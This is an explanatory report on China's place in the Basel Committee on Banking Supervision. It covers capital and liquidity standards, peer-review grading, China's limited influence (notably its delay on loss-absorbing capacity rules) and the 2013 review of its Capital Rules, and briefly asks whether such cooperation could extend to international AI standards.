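# China in the Basel Committee: what it shows about rivals sharing technical rules, and whether it carries over to AI

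## What is the Basel Committee, and how do its standards take effect?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees minimum standards for the world's larger banks. These standards are prudential rules, which aim to keep banks solvent and able to pay. The Committee is based in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, founded it at the end of 1974, just after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt had helped disrupt currency and banking markets, according to the Committee's own history. Its membership now extends well beyond the Group of Ten, after enlargements in 2009, when China joined, and in 2014.

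### Who decides, and what binds them

The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* page lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. China has two seats, held by its central bank, the People's Bank of China, and its bank supervisor, the National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA). The NFRA was called the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) from 2003 to 2018 and the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission (CBIRC) from 2018 to 2023. Hong Kong has its own seat. The United States has four, for the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and two other bank regulators. Russia's central bank is still listed, though the BIS has suspended its access to meetings.

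The Basel Committee's representatives are mostly heads of banking supervision and deputy governors. Under its *Charter*, they should have the authority to commit their institutions, and they decide by consensus. The four American agencies therefore cannot outvote the two Chinese ones, and in principle a single member that keeps objecting can delay a text.

According to the Basel Committee's *Policy development and implementation review* (2018), technical staff usually begin work on a standard in a working group that any member may join. The Committee then publishes a draft for public comment, normally for 90 days. Once members agree on a final version, they ask an oversight body of central bank governors and heads of supervision to endorse major decisions.

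At that point no bank has a new legal obligation, because the Committee's decisions have no legal force. Each member has to write the standard into domestic law through its own rule-making, by an agreed date. Lawyers call such standards soft law. Ortino's *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* contrasts them with trade and foreign investment, where states rely mainly on binding treaties. The Committee has no legal personality, and a country that departs from a Basel standard faces no formal legal penalty. The Charter also expressly allows members to set stricter domestic rules than the agreed minimum, which is known as over-compliance.

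Countries agree to common rules that nobody can enforce partly because their banks compete with each other. A country that makes its banks carry more capital puts them at a disadvantage against banks from a laxer country, so each supervisor has some reason to be lenient unless the others tighten too. A shared minimum limits this undercutting. But members also want to protect their own banks when they negotiate the standards, which Ortino argues produces weak compromises, and again when they legislate at home, where domestic interests can get their way. Ortino reports that many scholars and regulators see poor enforcement, more than poor drafting, as the system's biggest failing.

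The latest package shows how slowly soft law can become law. Members agreed on it between 2017 and 2019, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2023. By the end of September 2026, according to the Basel Committee, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published all the necessary rules, but only 47% had all of them in force. In the United States, regulators led by President Trump's appointees have proposed rules to implement the package as part of a wider set of changes since 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*, the net effect of those changes is to reduce required capital.

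### The capital ratio

Most of the Committee's work concerns a fraction that compares a bank's capital with its loans and investments. A bank funds these partly with money it owes, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. When loans go bad, the losses reduce the bank's capital before they reach depositors. Capital in this sense is a source of funding rather than a reserve of cash, and the bank may have lent all of it out.

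The capital ratio is a bank's loss-absorbing capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets after each has been multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. Take a bank with 100 of loans at a risk weight of 100% and 100 of government bonds at 0%:

$$\text{risk-weighted assets} = 100 \times 100\% + 100 \times 0\% = 100$$

If the bank has 8 of capital, its ratio is 8/100, or 8%. The other 192 of its funding comes from depositors and lenders. If it sells half the bonds and lends out the proceeds, its total assets stay at 200, but its risk-weighted assets rise to 150 and its ratio drops to 5.3%. If it instead keeps the bonds but has to write off 5 worth of the original loans, its capital falls to 3 and its ratio to about 3.2%.

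The Basel Committee's risk weights for government debt range from 0% for the best credit ratings to 150% for the worst. But a national supervisor may choose a lower weight for banks' holdings of their own government's debt in the domestic currency.

The kind of capital matters too. Common equity (in full, Common Equity Tier 1) consists of ordinary shares and retained profits, and it absorbs losses immediately. Additional Tier 1 capital, which must have no maturity date, can also absorb losses while the bank is still operating. Tier 2 capital takes losses when the bank fails, before depositors and general creditors do, according to *Definition of capital in Basel III* (2019) by the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), a training and support body that the Committee runs with the BIS. The Basel Committee now requires common equity of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, Tier 1 capital of at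 least 6% and total capital of at least 8%. It adds a buffer of 2.5% in common equity. A bank that dips into the buffer can keep operating but faces limits on payouts such as dividends. The bank in the example, with its 8%, could just meet the minimum but would have no buffer.

### From Basel I to final Basel III

The 8% figure dates from Basel I, the 1988 accord in which the Committee first agreed on a common minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. Members worried that big international banks' capital was eroding during the Latin American debt crisis, and they wanted to remove the unfair advantage that banks gained from lax national rules. Basel II, in 2004, introduced finer risk weights, which could draw on credit ratings and banks' own risk models. It also required supervisors to review each bank's capital and required banks to disclose more about it.

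Banks entered the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 with too much debt and too few assets they could quickly sell. The Committee responded with Basel III, agreed in 2010, which raised the minimum for common equity from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, or 7% with the buffer. The real increase was larger because the Committee also tightened the definition of common equity. The BIS's *Strengthened capital framework* says the old 2% equals only about 1% under the new definition for an average international bank. Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would spread to others, must hold extra capital.

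Basel III also introduced other limits, including a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. The leverage ratio is Tier 1 capital divided by all of a bank's exposures, on and off the balance sheet, with no risk weights. If all 8 of the example bank's capital is Tier 1 and it has nothing off its balance sheet, its leverage ratio is 8/200, or 4%. Shifting money from bonds to loans wouldn't change that ratio, so it is a useful backstop when the risk weights are wrong.

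Two further ratios deal with liquidity, the ability to pay when money is due. Under the liquidity coverage ratio, a bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover its expected net outflows over 30 days of severe stress. A bank that expects to pay out $30 million and take in $10 million over that period needs a stock of $20 million. Members phased this in from 60% of the full requirement in 2015 to 100% in 2019, according to the FSI's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio (LCR)* (2018). The net stable funding ratio covers a longer period. It divides the funding a bank can expect to keep for more than a year by the amount of such funding its assets require, and the result must be at least 100%. According to the FSI's *Net Stable Funding Ratio (NSFR)* (2018), well-spread retail deposits count as stable funding at 95% of their value, while a loan of a year or more to a financial institution requires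 stable funding for its full amount.

The large exposures limit, in force since 2019, caps what a bank can lose on one client or one group of connected clients at 25% of its Tier 1 capital. The cap is 15% between two G-SIBs. The example bank has Tier 1 capital of 8, so it could have no more than 2 at stake with any one company. The limit would not apply to its 100 of government bonds, since governments are among the exempt borrowers listed in the FSI's *Large exposures standard* (2022).

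Final Basel III, the set of revisions from 2017 to 2019, dealt mostly with risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the capital ratio. Studies had found that these varied across banks far more than differences in actual risk could explain, and a bank that sets its capital requirement with its own model has an incentive to find low risk. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) describes the main remedy, an "output floor". A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard weights, whatever its own models produce. If the example bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at 60 instead of 100, its 8 of capital would give a ratio of 13.3%. With the floor, it has to use 72.5, and the ratio is 11%.

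### How members grade one another

In 2012 the Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in which members report their progress and review each other's domestic rules. Under the Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), a review takes about a year. The country under review first assesses its own rules against the Basel text. A team of independent experts from other authorities then checks the rules line by line for places where they are weaker in substance than the Basel text. The team estimates how each gap affects the ratios of a sample of banks, which normally covers at least 60% of the relevant banking assets.

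The country can correct its rules during the review, up to a cut-off date, and the team grades the corrected version. A review is therefore partly a negotiation over the rules, but not over the grade. A second team checks the draft report, and the Committee then approves it by consensus. The country under review may comment but has no part in that decision.

Adam Farkas, then executive director of the European Banking Authority, led the team that reviewed China's liquidity coverage rules, for example, according to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III LCR regulations* (2017). He worked with two technical experts, one from the Financial Stability Institute and one from the United States. They relied on translated regulations and what the Chinese authorities told them, and they visited China to talk to officials and banks.

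There are four grades. "Compliant" means any gaps have no impact on financial stability or on fair competition between international banks. "Largely compliant" means the impact is limited, "partially non-compliant" means it is significant, and "non-compliant" means it is severe or the country has not adopted the standard. Until October 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant", which could sound worse than "non-compliant". The Basel Committee (2025) renamed it to make the order clearer, without changing the rest of the scale. Stricter rules in one area do not offset gaps in another.

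Rich founding members do not always get the top grade. In December 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) graded the United Kingdom "largely compliant" on both the net stable funding ratio and large exposures. Reviewers had earlier judged parts of the European Union's draft capital rules "materially non-compliant", GlobalCapital reported in *Europe’s bank capital definitions, risk-weight cherry-picking come under fire from Basel*.

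RCAP reviewers grade the text of a country's rules. If a rule matches the Basel standard, the Basel Committee does not expect them to check whether banks obey it. Their remit also excludes how well a country supervises its banks, which the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess in a separate programme. A government could therefore in principle earn top marks for rules it does not enforce. Scholars use the term "mock compliance" for adopting an international standard on paper while departing from it in practice.

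A bad grade also brings no penalty beyond publicity. The handbook does not provide for fines or suspension of membership. The Committee publishes the report, and later reviewers check the important gaps again. In the current round, a country that has not published its final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028 gets a provisional "non-compliant" grade on the Committee's website.

### Why China's record matters as evidence

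China has written most of these standards into its own rules, and foreign reviewers have mostly given those rules the top grade. No treaty required China to do this, and nobody could have fined it for refusing. Over the same years, China and the United States came to see each other as rivals. This makes it a natural case to cite in support of the hope that rival great powers can follow common technical standards, including in artificial intelligence (AI), and let outsiders check that they do.

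Good grades are not enough to support that hope. If Chinese leaders wanted stronger banks anyway and would have written much the same rules alone, the Committee gave them a convenient template, and we can learn little from the case about cooperation between rivals. If Chinese banks did not follow the rules, the grades measured only how well the rules were written. It also matters whether the arrangement kept working after relations worsened, because cooperation that began in friendlier times may not have been tested yet.

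Even a record that meets all these criteria might not carry over to AI. The United States loses little when a Chinese bank becomes sounder, and it may avoid a financial crisis. With AI, governments may care more about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival, than about how much they gain overall. AI may also have much higher security salience, the degree to which governments see a field as important to military power and national survival. A government willing to show a foreign supervisor its liquidity rules might well refuse to show a rival how it tests its most capable AI systems.

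## How did China get a seat, and how much has it shaped the rules?

China followed Basel standards for years before it had any say in them. The Committee published Basel I in 1988, only four years after China got a central bank and seven years before it had a commercial banking law. According to *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance* (Knaack, 2017), the Chinese authorities did not engage with Basel standards until 2003, the year they created the CBRC. One of the new regulator's first acts was to put Basel I into domestic rules, 15 years after its publication. In 2007 the CBRC described its approach to Basel II as "a gradual and long-term course". Banks were to make plans that suited their own situation and meet the standards in phases.

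Walter (2019), in *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting*, dates China's adoption of Basel standards earlier, with a phase of "copying" from the early 1990s to the early 2000s and one of "converging" from 2004 to 2015. Former senior policymakers in Beijing told him that regulators often translated Basel standards directly into Chinese rules. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a regulator can copy a standard long before its banks can meet it. On either account, China began adopting Basel standards before it joined the committee, so membership can't have been the original cause.

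Some of China's neighbours were less content with the Basel Committee. During the Basel II negotiations in the early 2000s, a group of Asia-Pacific central banks suggested an alternative because they thought Western members were ignoring their interests. Hong Kong's monetary authority backed an "Asian Basel". According to Walter, personal diplomacy by Andrew Crockett, who then ran the BIS, helped prevent this. The BIS had admitted China in 1996, when the country needed a lot of advice on financial reform, and Chinese officials remember the BIS as unusually open to them.

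### The enlargement of 2009

Until March 2009 the Basel Committee had 13 member countries: the United States, Canada, Japan and ten in Western Europe. The financial crisis led it to expand. In November 2008 the US government invited the Group of Seven rich democracies and 13 other countries to a Group of Twenty (G20) summit in Washington. The following March the Committee admitted Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia, and the rest of the G20 soon joined.

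The incumbents had often defended their small membership by arguing that their own firms dominated global finance, which was harder to argue after those firms had caused a global crisis. The Committee's chairman, Nout Wellink, said that new members would help it strengthen regulation worldwide, according to Risk.net's report *Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia join Basel Committee*. The report linked China's inclusion to the country's recent moves to speed up adoption of Basel II at its internationally active banks. The incumbents probably had a defensive motive too. Knaack notes that the leading powers resisted attempts to give the United Nations a real role in economic governance, and a wider Basel Committee kept the work in a forum they knew well.

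The new members wanted a say in the rules. Australia's bank regulator looked forward to "a strong voice" in the reforms that followed the crisis. China's official *People's Daily* wrote in September 2009 that membership of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) let China present its own needs as an emerging economy and increased its "discourse power", an official term for the ability to shape what others discuss and decide. China had joined the FSB, which coordinates financial standard-setters for the G20, that year. The crisis had also shown that regulatory failures in rich countries could do great damage elsewhere, so every large economy had reason to want to see what American and European supervisors were doing.

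China joined the Basel Committee through a process that the United States had started, and by then it was already adopting the committee's standards.

### Participation and influence

A country can take part in negotiations without affecting the outcome. Knaack draws two sources of influence from the research on global regulation. One is market size. If foreign banks need access to a country's market, its government can require them to meet its preferred standards in return. Walter cites a well-known account of Basel I in which the United States extracted concessions from Japan by threatening to shut Japanese banks out of New York and London.

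The other source is regulatory expertise. Supervisors with long experience and good data can draft proposals and defend them in technical working groups, while others mostly react. Officials from one emerging economy told Walter that they could not participate fully in some discussions because they lacked detailed data on their own banks.

China was a giant in trade, but its financial market was comparatively small and had few links across borders, and its supervisors had less experience than their counterparts in richer countries. The political scientist David Kempthorne concluded in 2015 that China therefore did not count as a leading jurisdiction in finance. Knaack agrees, citing earlier work by Walter on the supervisors' lack of experience. He argues that as long as the centre of global finance remained in the United States and Western Europe, no one should expect China to go from "rule-taker",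 a country that adopts what others have written, to first mover.

The making of Basel III fits this verdict. It was the first global banking standard that the Committee developed with China as a member, but Walter finds that the main disputes of 2009 and 2010, over capital and liquidity, were between the United States and Europe. Members had agreed on much of the package by September 2010, only 18 months after China joined. Duvvuri Subbarao, then governor of India's central bank, later complained that rich countries would settle a deal among themselves before presenting it to the formal meeting. He wrote that emerging markets had "a vote but not a voice". A later Indian deputy governor thought this was slowly changing. Chinese officials have been less openly critical, but the *People's Daily* conceded in 2016 that China's financial industry had mainly followed international standards and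 had lacked discourse power, or the ability to shape the debate.

Part of the argument about market size is now out of date. The FSB publishes a yearly list of G-SIBs, based on scores for how much damage each bank's failure could do. Mok (2026) reported in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* that the combined scores of Chinese banks passed those of American banks for the first time in 2026, a big change from the market Kempthorne described. But a bank's score rises with its size as well as its links to other institutions, so a bank that lends mostly at home can still rank high. The scores are therefore weaker evidence that foreign banks need China's market enough for Beijing to set terms.

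### Why stay in a club that others lead?

China and other emerging countries have complained loudly about Western dominance of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. They have complained much less about Basel, although Europeans and North Americans held the top posts at both the Basel Committee and the FSB when Walter wrote in 2019. No new member had left or threatened to leave, and the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) had not proposed a banking committee of their own.

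Walter's explanation is that membership offers benefits besides influence, including status and, above all, learning. Members' officials work with the world's most experienced supervisors and take what they learn back to their own agencies. Political leaders benefit too, because they can lose their jobs in a banking crisis. Members also get a closer view of risks building up in American and European banks, which is useful to governments that lost faith in the IMF's monitoring after 2008. On this account, newcomers get some benefit from Western dominance, because the most influential members also have the most to teach them.

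Senior Chinese officials have made statements consistent with this. In 2017 Zhou Xiaochuan, then governor of the central bank, said China was still focusing very much on its domestic agenda and had "a long way to go" before playing a more significant role in setting standards. Walter relies heavily on off-the-record interviews with current and former officials, and people who attend Basel meetings have some reason to call them worthwhile. But their governments stayed, and the idea of an Asian Basel did not revive even after the crisis had embarrassed Western regulators, which also suggests that the meetings were worthwhile.

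The explanation also implies that the bargain could weaken. As Chinese supervisors catch up, they have less to learn, and as Chinese banks expand abroad, the content of the rules matters more to them. Walter therefore expects influence to become a bigger goal. He describes a third phase in China's approach, "innovating", which began around 2016 and in which China has adapted the standards more freely to its own circumstances and its officials have seemed more confident that they can shape outcomes. Other participants told him that China's influence had grown since 2009 but was still below that of the United States and the major European members.

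Members with little individual influence can block proposals together because the Committee works by consensus. After the crisis, some members wanted to stop allowing a zero risk weight for a government's own debt. Several rich and emerging members objected, and in December 2017 the Committee acknowledged it had no consensus, so the option survived. Emerging countries also successfully pushed, alongside European members and development banks, for softer capital rules for trade finance than those proposed. These cases show that newcomers can protect their interests when they have allies, but Walter does not single out China as the leader in either.

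### More time for China's biggest banks

Gruin, Knaack and Xu (2018) see China's influence on global financial rules as growing. In *Tailoring for Development*, they ask what this means for other developing countries, whose policymakers have to work within rules designed largely for richer economies. "Tailoring" means fitting common standards to a country's stage of development. The clearest example involving China's banks comes from the FSB.

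After the crisis, governments wanted a way to let a huge bank fail without a public bailout. The FSB therefore set a minimum for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC). A G-SIB must have enough capital and suitable long-term debt that, if it fails, the authorities can impose losses on investors and rebuild the bank. Ordinary deposits don't count toward the minimum, because the rule is meant to protect depositors.

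That was awkward for China because its banks relied on cheap deposits, whereas Western banks already raised a lot of money by selling bonds. Under the FSB's draft of November 2014, G-SIBs based in emerging markets would not initially have to meet the common minimum. There were three such banks, all Chinese: Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China.

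GlobalCapital's *Why carving China's banks out from TLAC is wrong* accused the Chinese authorities of forcing the exemption and called it "extortion". The FSB had promised a deal by that month, so a member that held out could demand large concessions. The accusation is plausible in a body that works by consensus, but it is a commentator's inference, and the piece gives no account of the negotiations. It also criticised the FSB for publishing no justification for the exemption.

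Bank of China did put its case in writing. In Bank of China Frankfurt Branch's *Feedback on TLAC proposal term sheet*, which supplements a submission from the bank's head office, the branch supported the exemption. If the FSB insisted on including emerging markets, it wanted the rule to start after 2023 and phase in over 10 to 12 years. It gave several reasons:

- Deposits made up 80% of the debts of the three Chinese G-SIBs.
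- China's bond market could hardly absorb the new debt if all three banks issued it at once. The main buyers of bonds were other financial institutions, and the proposal discouraged G-SIBs from holding each other's TLAC debt.
- Many emerging-market G-SIBs did less business abroad and in derivatives, so their failure would spread less.

The branch also calculated how much more capital major Chinese banks would need. They already needed 11.5% of risk-weighted assets, including buffers. The range of minimums then under consideration would raise that to between 19.5% and 23.5%, an increase of 8 to 12 percentage points. At no more than one point a year, the increase would take about a decade.

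The exemption did not survive. In November 2015 the FSB (2015) issued a final standard that covered every G-SIB but gave those from emerging markets six more years at each stage:

| Minimum TLAC | Most G-SIBs | Emerging-market G-SIBs |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of risk-weighted assets and 6% of the leverage ratio's denominator | 1 January 2019 | 1 January 2025 |
| 18% of risk-weighted assets and 6.75% of the leverage ratio's denominator | 1 January 2022 | 1 January 2028 |

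The later dates would move forward if, within five years, corporate debt markets in these economies reached 55% of GDP.

A press report from that week, reposted in Kekenet's *全球监管新规要求中国大银行额外发行债券* (2015), said that many people had seen the exemption as a sop to China, and that the FSB dropped it amid criticism that it was unfair to other banks. The report put the three Chinese banks' shortfall at €355 billion, which was nearly a third of the total for all G-SIBs and equal to about a third of all the bonds that Chinese banks then had outstanding. The request for more time therefore had a practical basis. One analyst doubted that the rule made sense for state-owned banks at all, since the public, as their owner, would bear their losses.

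China got a delay, but on much less generous terms than Bank of China had asked for. By the branch's method, an 18% minimum meant an increase of ten percentage points, which would have taken into the 2030s to phase in at its proposed pace. The text refers to "emerging market economies" in general, but the only banks it helped at the time were Chinese, including China Construction Bank, which had joined the list days earlier. The delay is the best evidence of Chinese influence on a global banking standard, but that influence was limited to the date, and Chinese banks ended up with the same minimums as everyone else.

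China then kept to the timetable. CGTN (2021), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that domestic rules adopted the FSB's levels and its 2025 and 2028 dates for the four banks. A fifth, Bank of Communications, joined the G-SIB list in 2023. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reported that all five stayed on the list in November 2026, with ICBC in the third of five buckets. Higher buckets carry higher capital requirements, and only JPMorgan Chase ranked above ICBC's bucket.

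The bond market that Bank of China had thought too small has so far absorbed the banks' TLAC bonds. Chinese banks issued 476 billion yuan of them in the first 11 months of 2026 (Caixin, *五家中资银行G-SIBs档位不变 年内TLAC债券已发行4760亿元*, 2026). Chinese G-SIBs also added 500 billion yuan to their margin above the minimum ahead of the 2028 increase (Mok, *Chinese G-Sibs add 500bn yuan to TLAC headroom*, 2026). In this case, the banks seem to have used the extra time to prepare for the requirements rather than avoid them.

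### What to call lending outside the banks

China's other dispute with the FSB was over the term "shadow banking", which the FSB used for lending and deposit-like products outside the balance sheets that bank rules cover. The term suggests that the sector is hiding from regulators, which invites tighter control. In China the sector was growing quickly and included online payment and lending firms that the government wanted to encourage.

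According to Knaack and Gruin's *From shadow banking to digital financial inclusion* (2017), Chinese policymakers at first accepted the FSB's term "shadow banking" but began to challenge it about five years later. They preferred the terms "fintech" and "financial inclusion", which means access to financial services for people whom banks don't serve. Knaack and Gruin find that global regulators were reluctant to change their approach to suit developing countries, so the Chinese authorities relabelled the sector themselves to give it more legitimacy.

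China may have had more success later. By 2019 the FSB had replaced "shadow banking" with "non-bank financial intermediation" in the title of its annual report. Walter suggests that China's patient investment in influence "may have paid off" here, but he offers no direct evidence that China caused the change. The new name is neutral and isn't the one China was promoting. China's official language was also inconsistent. In 2017 its finance ministry published a statement that still used "shadow banking" and praised the FSB's progress in making the sector safer.

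### Rule-taker or co-author?

China has behaved differently in the IMF and the World Bank, where it took its seat in 1980. *China and the Global Economic Order* (Chin and Gallagher, 2025) describes it as largely a rule-taker there for two decades. It then became a "rule-shaker" inside the two institutions and a "rule-maker" outside them, helping to found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the BRICS countries' New Development Bank. Each role strengthened the other. Because China could take its money and partners elsewhere, it had more influence when it asked for reform.

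China has built no alternative to the Basel Committee, so it cannot credibly threaten to leave. It could help pay for a new development bank, but a rival committee of supervisors would have needed expertise and credibility. Walter argues that a BRICS or Asian body would have had less of both than the Basel Committee.

On this evidence, China has mainly accepted rules that others wrote. It won a six-year delay that mattered to its largest banks, may have helped change the title of a report, and could join other members in blocking what it disliked. None of the cases here shows China drafting a major part of a Basel standard or persuading the Committee to adopt a Chinese model. This judgement may not hold, because most of the research behind it dates from 2015 to 2019 and China's banks have since become more important in the global system.

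China's case is better evidence that a rising power will adopt an existing standard than that two rivals can write one together. When China joined, the Committee had been working for 35 years and its members had used its capital ratio for two decades, and China had already decided that it wanted to learn from them.

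## What did China enact, and what did the foreign reviewers find?

China wrote the post-crisis standards into its rules early, and in places it went beyond them. In June 2011 the CBRC issued a rule setting a minimum leverage ratio of 4%, compared with the 3% the Basel Committee had agreed the previous December. Large banks had until the end of 2013 to comply and smaller ones until the end of 2016, while the Committee's minimum became binding only in 2018. A bank with 8 of Tier 1 capital can have exposures of up to 267 under a 3% minimum, but only 200 under a 4% one.

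### The Capital Rules of 2012

The main legislation came in June 2012, when the CBRC issued the Capital Rules for Commercial Banks with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. The rules took effect on 1 January 2013, the date the Committee had set for Basel III. The United States and the European Union started a year later.

The report of the first foreign review of these rules, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), lists where they differ from the Basel text. The minimum ratios were close:

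| Minimum, as % of risk-weighted assets | Basel III | China |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity | 4.5 | 5 |
| Common equity with the buffer | 7 | 7.5 |
| Tier 1 capital | 6 | 6 |
| Total capital | 8 | 8 |

The extra half point meant that more of Chinese banks' capital had to be common equity, but it did not require more capital overall, because China's minimum for total capital matches the Committee's. China's timetable was tougher, since banks had to meet the minimums at once, without the Committee's phase-in, and the buffer started in 2013 instead of 2016.

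The Committee writes its standards for internationally active banks, and China had six. The Capital Rules covered all 511 of China's commercial banks, including small lenders with no business abroad. The rules excluded three "policy banks", which are owned and guaranteed by the state and finance government priorities.

Chinese risk weights were often higher too. A home loan carried a weight of 50%, compared with 35% under Basel. A stake in an industrial or commercial company usually carried 1,250%, so at the 8% minimum a bank needed capital equal to the whole stake (1,250% × 8% = 100%). Basel's weight was 100% for stakes below a certain size, which required capital equal to 8% of the stake.

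In other areas the CBRC left out the more complicated parts of the Basel text. It offered only the simplest of the Committee's three methods for measuring the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract defaults. It did not let banks trade on the correlation between borrowers' defaults, so it wrote no rules for such trades. The reviewers did not object to the missing methods, because the Committee does not require members to offer every one.

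### How the 2013 review worked

The review began in January 2013 with the CBRC's self-assessment. Luigi Federico Signorini of the Bank of Italy led the foreign team. Its six technical experts came from central banks and regulators in Germany, the United States, Italy, the United Kingdom, Brazil and South Korea. The American expert worked for the Federal Reserve Board, and another American official, from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, sat on the separate team that checked the draft report.

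The reviewers depended on the CBRC for much of their information. They read the Chinese rules in the CBRC's English translations. In a few places, such as the rules on market risk and disclosure, they compared the translation with the original and found it generally appropriate. The CBRC also gathered the bank data, normally from 12 banks with about 80% of domestic banking assets, but for some findings from only the six largest, with about 63%.

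The team had two partial safeguards. In Beijing, it met several internationally active banks and two accounting firms as well as the CBRC and the central bank, so it heard from people outside the regulator. And where the effect of a gap was unclear, the CBRC had to show that the gap did not matter.

The team also had to decide which Chinese documents counted as law. RCAP reviewers consider only binding rules. The CBRC issues "regulations", such as the Capital Rules, and lower-ranking "regulatory documents", such as notices, which contained much of the detail. The team applied seven tests to the lower-ranking documents:

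- The document has a place in a clear and transparent legal hierarchy.
- Anyone can read it free of charge.
- Banks and supervisors both treat it as binding.
- A court would generally uphold it.
- There are precedents for enforcing it.
- Banks understand what happens if they break it, and it has a similar practical effect to a higher-ranking law.
- Its language is clear and matches the Basel provision in substance, with requirements rather than mere guidance.

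The CBRC pointed to a judicial interpretation that lets courts refer to regulatory documents in administrative cases, and to its own legal power to act against banks that violate those documents. Chinese banks and accounting firms confirmed that they regarded the documents as binding. The CBRC also gave an example of enforcement from early 2013. A medium-sized bank had expanded too fast for its capital, so the CBRC ordered it to reduce its risks by a deadline and stopped it from opening branches.

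The team accepted the documents on all seven tests, though it had less evidence for some than for others. For instance, the report gives a legal argument that judges would uphold a notice, but cites no case in which they had done so.

### About 90 corrections

The status of notices mattered because the CBRC used them to correct its rules during the review. On 19 July 2013, the cut-off date the reviewers had set, the CBRC issued four notices that fixed about 90 gaps. One is a set of more than 60 questions and answers.

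Some of the corrections were substantial. The original rules set a floor on capital requirements for banks approved to use their own risk models, but only for three years, although the Committee had agreed in 2009 to keep such floors indefinitely. The CBRC extended the floor. It also made banks deduct cross-holdings with other financial firms, such as insurers, from their capital. The original rules required this only for cross-holdings with other banks, but when a bank and an insurer buy each other's shares, both can report more capital although neither can absorb more losses. Another notice introduced rules for exposures to central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between the two sides of a trade.

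Many other corrections placed no burden on China at the time. The CBRC added a series of missing conditions for the most advanced method of measuring operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, failed systems and the like. No Chinese bank had begun applying to use that method, and none yet had approval to use its own models for credit or market risk.

Even so, these corrections, made in about seven months, are the most direct evidence that peer review changed Chinese rules. The number of corrections may overstate the foreign reviewers' influence, since the CBRC said it had found some of the gaps during its self-assessment.

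### Two lower grades

The CBRC decided not to correct everything, and the reviewers counted 36 remaining gaps. They judged 29 of these immaterial and seven "potentially material", meaning that they were not material at the time but could become so if circumstances changed. The Basel Committee's *Basel III regulatory consistency assessment (Level 2)* (2013) rated 12 of the 14 components "compliant" and two "largely compliant", and gave an overall grade of "compliant".

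One of the two lower grades was for disclosure. The Capital Rules made banks publish their total bad loans but not a breakdown by industry or type of borrower, so an investor might not see when bad loans were concentrated in one sector. Some banks gave such figures in their annual reports anyway, but the reviewers wanted the rules to require them. The other lower grade was for the standard method of weighting credit risk, mainly because of a gap that would open if rating agencies downgraded the Chinese government.

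The reviewers accepted a different Chinese safeguard in place of Basel's rule on overdue loans. The Basel rule raised a loan's risk weight to 150% when it was more than 90 days overdue and the bank had set aside less than 20% of its value against losses. China had no such rule. The CBRC answered that it instead made banks hold large provisions, equal to at least 2.5% of all loans or 150% of bad loans, whichever was higher. At the end of 2012, bad loans were 0.95% of all loans, so the 2.5% minimum applied, because 150% of bad loans was only about 1.4% of all loans. Banks had set aside nearly three times the value of their bad loans.

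The reviewers calculated that the rule's absence changed the largest banks' capital ratios by 0.28 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and called the gap immaterial. That conclusion depends on accurate figures for bad loans, but the review did not examine how well banks classified their loans.

China's good overall grade was also partly due to the simplicity of its banks. A missing rule has no effect on capital ratios if no bank does the business it would cover. The team found seven gaps in the rules on securitisation, the packaging of loans into tradable securities. It dismissed them because they dealt mainly with support for a type of short-term security that did not exist in China. The securitisation market came to less than 0.02% of commercial banks' assets. In a country with a large securitisation market, the same gaps might have lowered the grade.

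The reviewers knew about this problem. They noted that banks needed the CBRC's approval for new products, which would give the regulator time to write the missing rules. They looked only three years ahead because Chinese finance was changing so quickly, and they suggested a follow-up review.

### A fixed risk weight

The gap that a downgrade would open was mainly about lending between Chinese banks. The Basel text let a country tie the risk weight of claims on its banks to its government's credit rating, and China said it had chosen that option. The weight was 20% if the government's rating was AA− or better, and 50% if it was between A+ and A−. But in the Capital Rules the CBRC fixed the weight at 25% for claims of more than three months, whatever the rating. On 100 of such claims, at the minimum ratio of 8%, a bank needs this much capital:

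$$\text{capital} = 100 \times \text{risk weight} \times 8\%$$

| Rule | Risk weight | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| China, at any rating | 25% | 2.0 |
| Basel, government rated AA− or better | 20% | 1.6 |
| Basel, government rated A+ to A− | 50% | 4.0 |

While China's rating stayed at AA−, its rule required a quarter more capital than Basel's. If China were downgraded one notch, the same rule would require only half as much capital as Basel's.

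The CBRC calculated that raising the weight from 25% to 50% would increase the six largest banks' risk-weighted assets by an average of 1.29%. A bank with a capital ratio of 12% would then see it fall to 12/1.0129, or 11.85%. This fits the CBRC's estimate that, after a downgrade, Chinese rules would overstate these banks' ratios by about 15 basis points. The reviewers added 3 or 4 basis points for a similar fixed weight on claims on public bodies.

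They then accounted for the likelihood of a downgrade, using S&P's records of past changes in government ratings. For the most affected large bank, the expected overstatement from claims on other banks was 3 to 6 basis points over three years, depending on how closely the rating agencies' decisions move together. This small expected effect supported the decision to grade China "compliant" overall.

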